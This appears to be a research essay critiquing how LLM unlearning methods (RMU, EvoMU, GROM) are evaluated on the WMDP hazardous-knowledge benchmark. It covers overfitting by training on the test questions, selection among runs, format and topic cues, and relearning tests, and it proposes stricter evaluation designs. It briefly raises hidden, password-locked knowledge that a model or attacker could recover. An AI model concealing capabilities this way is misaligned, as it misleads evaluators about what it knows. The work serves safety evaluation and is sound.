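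If a model picks far more correct options on a multiple-choice test than a model never taught the material would after the same training, it still has information about the answers, even if its explanations are incoherent. But a return to 69.5% on the test may overstate how much of the knowledge someone could get out of the model in usable form.

### When nothing comes back

A failure to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than a success. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not bring back the others. Some methods also aim to make further training harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and a broad enough search for training settings raised the unlearned model's accuracy to that of the original model given the same training. A developer's single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence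 that the knowledge is gone.

The discussion under Roger's post describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a model is truly resistant to further training and its knowledge is accessible only when a user types a password. A relearning test would find nothing, although all the information would still be in the weights.

Another commenter asks whether the test is too strict, since removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole that a little training on the subject would quickly fill. Roger replies that if a little training can turn the hole back into the facts, there is little assurance that an attacker, or the model itself, couldn't recover them too. This seems right, because a hole whose shape depends on the facts still carries information about them.

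## How methods come to fit the test

A developer can lower a model's WMDP score to 25% by making the model worse at that test in particular, while leaving much of the wider hazardous knowledge in place. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers choose the forget set, the settings and when to stop training, and if the WMDP score guides those choices, the finished method may be better at lowering the score than at removing hazardous knowledge.

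### Training on the questions or their sources

Li and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using limited samples, so they designed RMU assuming that a developer can't see the test questions. But their biology forget set includes the papers they wrote the questions from. Suppose a baking test takes its questions from ten cookbooks, and the forget set contains the same ten. A model that forgot only those cookbooks would fail the test but might still know how to bake from other texts.

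RMU doesn't seem to need this overlap. The forget set for cybersecurity came from a search of GitHub by topic, and the one for a side experiment on law came from openly licensed textbooks with most of the exercises removed. Accuracy still fell to about 25% on the questions in both subjects.

Other developers train on the test questions. The appendix to *EvoMU* describes the forget set as the WMDP biology questions, and the paper measures forgetting by accuracy on those questions. Given a question and its options, the model is trained to assign a lower probability to the correct one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 73% to 25% on the biology questions and from 65% to 53% on MMLU. The model may only have learned to avoid the right answers on this test, but its score would count as complete success under the usual criterion.

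The training settings suggest the effect was broader than that. Training lasted 300 steps with a batch size of one, so if each step used one question, the model trained on at most 300 of the 1,273. Even if accuracy had dropped to zero on those and stayed at 73% on the rest, the overall score would still have been 56%. Training must therefore have lowered accuracy on many questions that the model never trained on. It must have affected how the model handles something the questions share, such as their subject, format or the general ability they require.

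In *GROM*, a related method, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) also describe the biology questions as their forget set, but later in the same appendix they write that the forget data came from WMDP's forget corpus, which consists of research papers. The later description is more specific, so they probably did not train on the test. Papers should state plainly whether the model was trained on the test questions, because the same 25% accuracy is much weaker evidence if it was.

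### Choosing among runs

Even if the model never trains on the questions, a developer can fit a method to them by trying many settings and reporting the best result. Suppose 50 models all guess on the 1,273 biology questions. Their scores vary around 25% with a standard error of 1.21 points, and the lowest of 50 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors below the mean:

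$$25\% - 2.25 \times 1.21\% \approx 22.3\%$$

Luck alone therefore puts the lowest score about 2.7 points below chance. The last column below shows the same calculation for models that still have some knowledge and would average 28% over many similar questions.

| Number of runs | Expected lowest score if all models guess (%) | Expected lowest score if the true score is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
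| 10 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 24.8 |

A developer with 50 models whose true score is 28% can expect one of them to score almost exactly 25%. On new questions, that model would score about 28%, equivalent to knowing 4% of the answers and guessing the rest. The effect is smaller if the models tend to get the same questions right, as models with the same starting point often do. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the lowest score among 50 models that only guess would be about 1.9 points below chance instead of 2.7.

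Real runs also differ in their settings, so choosing the lowest score favours the settings that damage the model most. For RMU, Li and colleagues tried different layers to change and three training lengths, up to 90 combinations on a model with 32 layers. They don't report which score they used to choose the final settings. The best weight for the retain loss was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B, so each new model seems to need its own search. They also tuned the older methods, so the comparison with RMU was not one-sided.

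EvoMU automates this kind of search. A language model writes ten candidate loss functions, the program trains a model with each, and the language model then revises the most successful ones. One search tests 65 candidates and ranks them by the average of a forgetting score and a score for general ability. Batorski and colleagues use an average of the same kind to compare methods on WMDP:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(1 - \text{WMDP accuracy}) + \text{MMLU accuracy}}{2}$$

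This formula rewards every further drop in WMDP accuracy, even below the score of a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, that score would be about 40% on the biology questions. The second row below shows a hypothetical model that has lost all the hazardous knowledge and nothing else.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
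| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73 | 65 | 0.46 |
| Ignorant but undamaged (hypothetical) | 40 | 65 | 0.625 |
| GROM | 29 | 55 | 0.63 |
| EvoMU, loss found on WMDP | 25 | 53 | 0.64 |
| EvoMU, loss found on TOFU | 33 | 62 | 0.645 |

The hypothetical model is the ideal result of unlearning, yet it ranks below all three unlearned models. The margins are small and the 40% comes from smaller models, but a stronger model without the hazardous knowledge would probably score above 40%, which would widen the margins. A search guided by this formula would choose a damaged model over the ideal one.

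The last row comes from a check against overfitting. *EvoMU* applies a loss found on TOFU to WMDP without changing it, and presents the good result as evidence that the search does not simply overfit each benchmark. But the two losses are nearly identical. Write Δ<sub>f</sub> for the change in the log-probability of the forget-set answers since the start of training, and Δ<sub>r</sub> for the change on the retain set. The TOFU search chose

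$$1.2\,\Delta_f - \Delta_r$$

and the WMDP search chose

$$1.5\,\Delta_f - \Delta_r$$

The search on WMDP changed only a weight and the length of training, which lowered WMDP accuracy from 33% to 25% and MMLU accuracy by nine points. The formula works on both benchmarks, so the check supports it. But the check can't show that the model lost knowledge beyond the test, because the forget set was still the WMDP questions.

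### Failing by format

A model unlearned on multiple-choice questions may learn to fail at multiple choice. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with NPO on WMDP-style questions and another with RMU on research papers, then retrained each on retain-set material in both formats. The lost accuracy tended to return after fewer samples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format, so some of what unlearning had changed was specific to the format.

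Developers can also choose a method to suit a test's format. GROM has one version for benchmarks based on what a model writes, which lowers the probability of words that are distinctive of the forget set. Its version for WMDP scrambles activations because, as Batorski and colleagues explain, the answer is only a letter, so making the hazardous words less likely has little effect on the score. This is a sensible way to lower a multiple-choice score, but the better version for WMDP might not be the better one for a chatbot, whose users ask open questions.

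A simple way to check whether unlearning has taught a model to fail at four-option questions in general is to ask it such questions about a subject that the developer did not target. RMU did not cause this general failure in Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B or Mixtral. After RMU had removed biology and cybersecurity, accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions was unchanged at 45.8% for Zephyr-7B, and fell from 58.6% to 55.4% for Yi-34B and from 55.2% to 54.7% for Mixtral.

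### Failing by topic

A model may have learned to fail whenever certain words appear, and this is harder to rule out. The WMDP training sets make vocabulary an easy cue. Li and colleagues collected the cybersecurity forget set by searching for terms from offensive security, and the matching retain set by searching for terms such as "databases" and "web development". They used keywords to exclude papers on the test's topics from the biology retain set. RMU replaced both retain sets with Wikipedia text, which is even easier to tell apart from virology papers. Training on such data does little to teach a model the difference between a dangerous paper about viruses and a harmless one.

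GROM demonstrates how little a method has to do to reach a low score. It changes one matrix in one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which takes about 12 seconds. On every token of hazardous text, it tries to add the same random vector **u**, scaled by a constant *c*, to the matrix's output, and on Wikipedia text it tries to add nothing. With the same target for every token, the paper's formula for the edited matrix simplifies to

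$$(W + P)\,x = Wx + c\,g(x)\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad g(x) = w_f\,\bar{x}_f^{\top} A^{-1} x$$

Here *W* is the original matrix, *P* is the edit, *x* is the input, and x̄<sub>f</sub> is the average input on hazardous text. The matrix *A* is calculated from the hazardous and Wikipedia inputs, and *w*<sub>f</sub> is a weight. The number *g*(*x*) measures how much the input resembles hazardous text.

The edit therefore only detects a kind of text and adds a disturbance when it finds a match. No part of it targets an individual fact, and subtracting *P* would restore the original model. Even so, it lowered biology accuracy from 73% to 29%, which would count as near random in many papers.

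Batorski and colleagues argue that GROM removes content rather than hiding it, because the content does not return when they round the model's weights to four bits. This rounding does undo some other methods. But they ran the test on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using the version of GROM that suppresses words. Even if GROM's effect on WMDP survived the rounding, that would show only that the disturbance is robust. The model could still have the facts.

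A topic detector would also explain why a small part of the forget set can be enough, which researchers call a coreset effect. Two signs of this effect are EvoMU's 300 training steps and GROM's use of a fixed-size sample of the forget text, however large the forget set is. A method that uses only a few hundred examples can't remove, one by one, facts that appear only in the others. If accuracy falls on those facts too, the method must be acting on something they have in common. They may depend on the same background knowledge, in which case removing it could be real forgetting, or they may share only a vocabulary. Either way, a developer who unlearns with a corpus of thousands of papers can't take a score of 25% as evidence that the model has forgotten what each paper contains.

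Thaker and colleagues made a similar criticism of unlearning benchmarks in a 2024 position paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*. According to Feng and colleagues, the paper shows that unlearning methods tend to overfit to narrowly defined forget and retain sets, and that changes to the queries can significantly alter measured success even when they aren't designed as an attack. If a method works by detecting the topic, rewording a hazardous question could remove the cue and bring the answer back, while adding hazardous vocabulary to a harmless question could make the model fail. Pan and Wang saw something like the second effect when a conversation about hazardous biology disrupted an RMU model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

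### The 122 private questions

The best evidence that RMU's results extend beyond the public test comes from the 122 biology questions that experts had judged too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after RMU. Both times, it scored about as well as it did on the public questions, where accuracy fell by about 32 points.

A fall of that size on 122 questions is more than five standard errors, so luck can't explain it. It also counters an important objection to WMDP, that unlearning might remove the milder public material and leave the most dangerous knowledge. For this model and method, the public score was a reasonable predictor of the private one.

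But the private questions were originally part of the same test and share its writing process, threat models and four-option format. Their source papers may also be in the forget set. A model that failed whenever it saw a multiple-choice question about viruses would do badly on both sets. The result makes it unlikely that RMU affected only the published questions, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or fails because the topic triggers a failure.

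The private set is also too small to show that a score has reached chance. On 122 questions, 95% of guessers score between 17% and 33%. A model that scores 31% could have a true accuracy from about 23% to 39%. The experiment covers one model and one method, and outsiders can't easily repeat it on newer models or methods because the questions are private.

### Losing ordinary virology and computer security

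A method can also remove too much knowledge, as RMU did with the ordinary virology and computer security that MMLU covers. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B (%) | Yi-34B (%) | Mixtral-8x7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
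| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU reduced accuracy on introductory virology to chance in Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, below their accuracy on the hazardous biology it was meant to remove. In Mixtral, the two accuracies ended up almost equal. These losses are further evidence that RMU did not narrowly fit the WMDP questions, since it also lowered accuracy on questions from an unrelated test.

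The MMLU average conceals the problem because the two subjects make up so little of it. MMLU has 14,042 questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. Zephyr-7B lost 44 correct answers in virology and 20 in computer security, which lowered its overall score by

$$\frac{44 + 20}{14{,}042} \approx 0.46 \text{ points}$$

If a developer reported only that MMLU had fallen by one point, readers would not know that the model could no longer answer basic questions about viruses. That loss matters to medical students and to people who defend computer networks. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. This would help those professionals, but the developer would have to verify who they are, and students would probably still get the damaged model.

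### Making the test harder to fit

The most useful safeguard is to keep some questions, and the documents behind them, out of the whole process. The developer would divide the questions by source paper before training, put the papers for one half in the forget set, and leave out the papers for the other half. Deeb and Roger use a similar split to test whether knowledge returns after further training, while this one tests how far unlearning spreads. Adding ordinary questions from the same field helps to interpret the result.

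| Questions whose sources are in the forget set | Held-out hazardous questions | Ordinary questions in the field | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change | The method affected only the facts it trained on |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change | The method removed or suppressed the hazardous part of the field |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The method suppressed or damaged the field as a whole |

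RMU's results on the private questions and on MMLU virology look most like the last row. In all of these cases, relearning tests are still needed to tell whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

Holding out a whole topic is a stricter test than holding out random questions, because the vocabulary changes as well. One of WMDP's six biology categories, viral vector research, has 228 questions, and random guessing would score between 19% and 31% on it 95% of the time. That many questions are enough to detect a large difference between topics but not a small one. The held-out facts must also be hard to guess from the rest. On TOFU, training a model on questions about some invented authors raised its score on questions about other invented authors it had never seen.

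A private test is most informative when different people write it, using different source papers and a different format. An outside organisation could hold the questions and return only the scores. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a model, because a developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the best can benefit from luck as much as on a public test.

Rewording questions can reveal whether a model's failures depend on particular phrases. Testers should change the wording of hazardous questions while keeping their meaning, and replace some of the wrong options. They should also put hazardous-sounding words into harmless questions, such as how many letters are in "virology". If a model could answer that before unlearning but not after, it is reacting to the word.

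Developers should fix the settings and the stopping rule before they see the final test score. Li and colleagues also released textbook forget sets for economics, law and physics, so a developer could tune a method on one of those subjects and then apply it to biology once. If tuning on WMDP is unavoidable, the developer should tune on one part of the questions and report the score on the rest, along with the number of runs and the spread of their results. Once the score reaches the ignorance baseline, the developer should not treat further drops as improvements.

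The developer should test the chosen model in several answer formats, including at least one not used in training or tuning. For a method like GROM, which has a separate version for multiple choice, this means giving the WMDP version the questions without answer options and having it write its answers.
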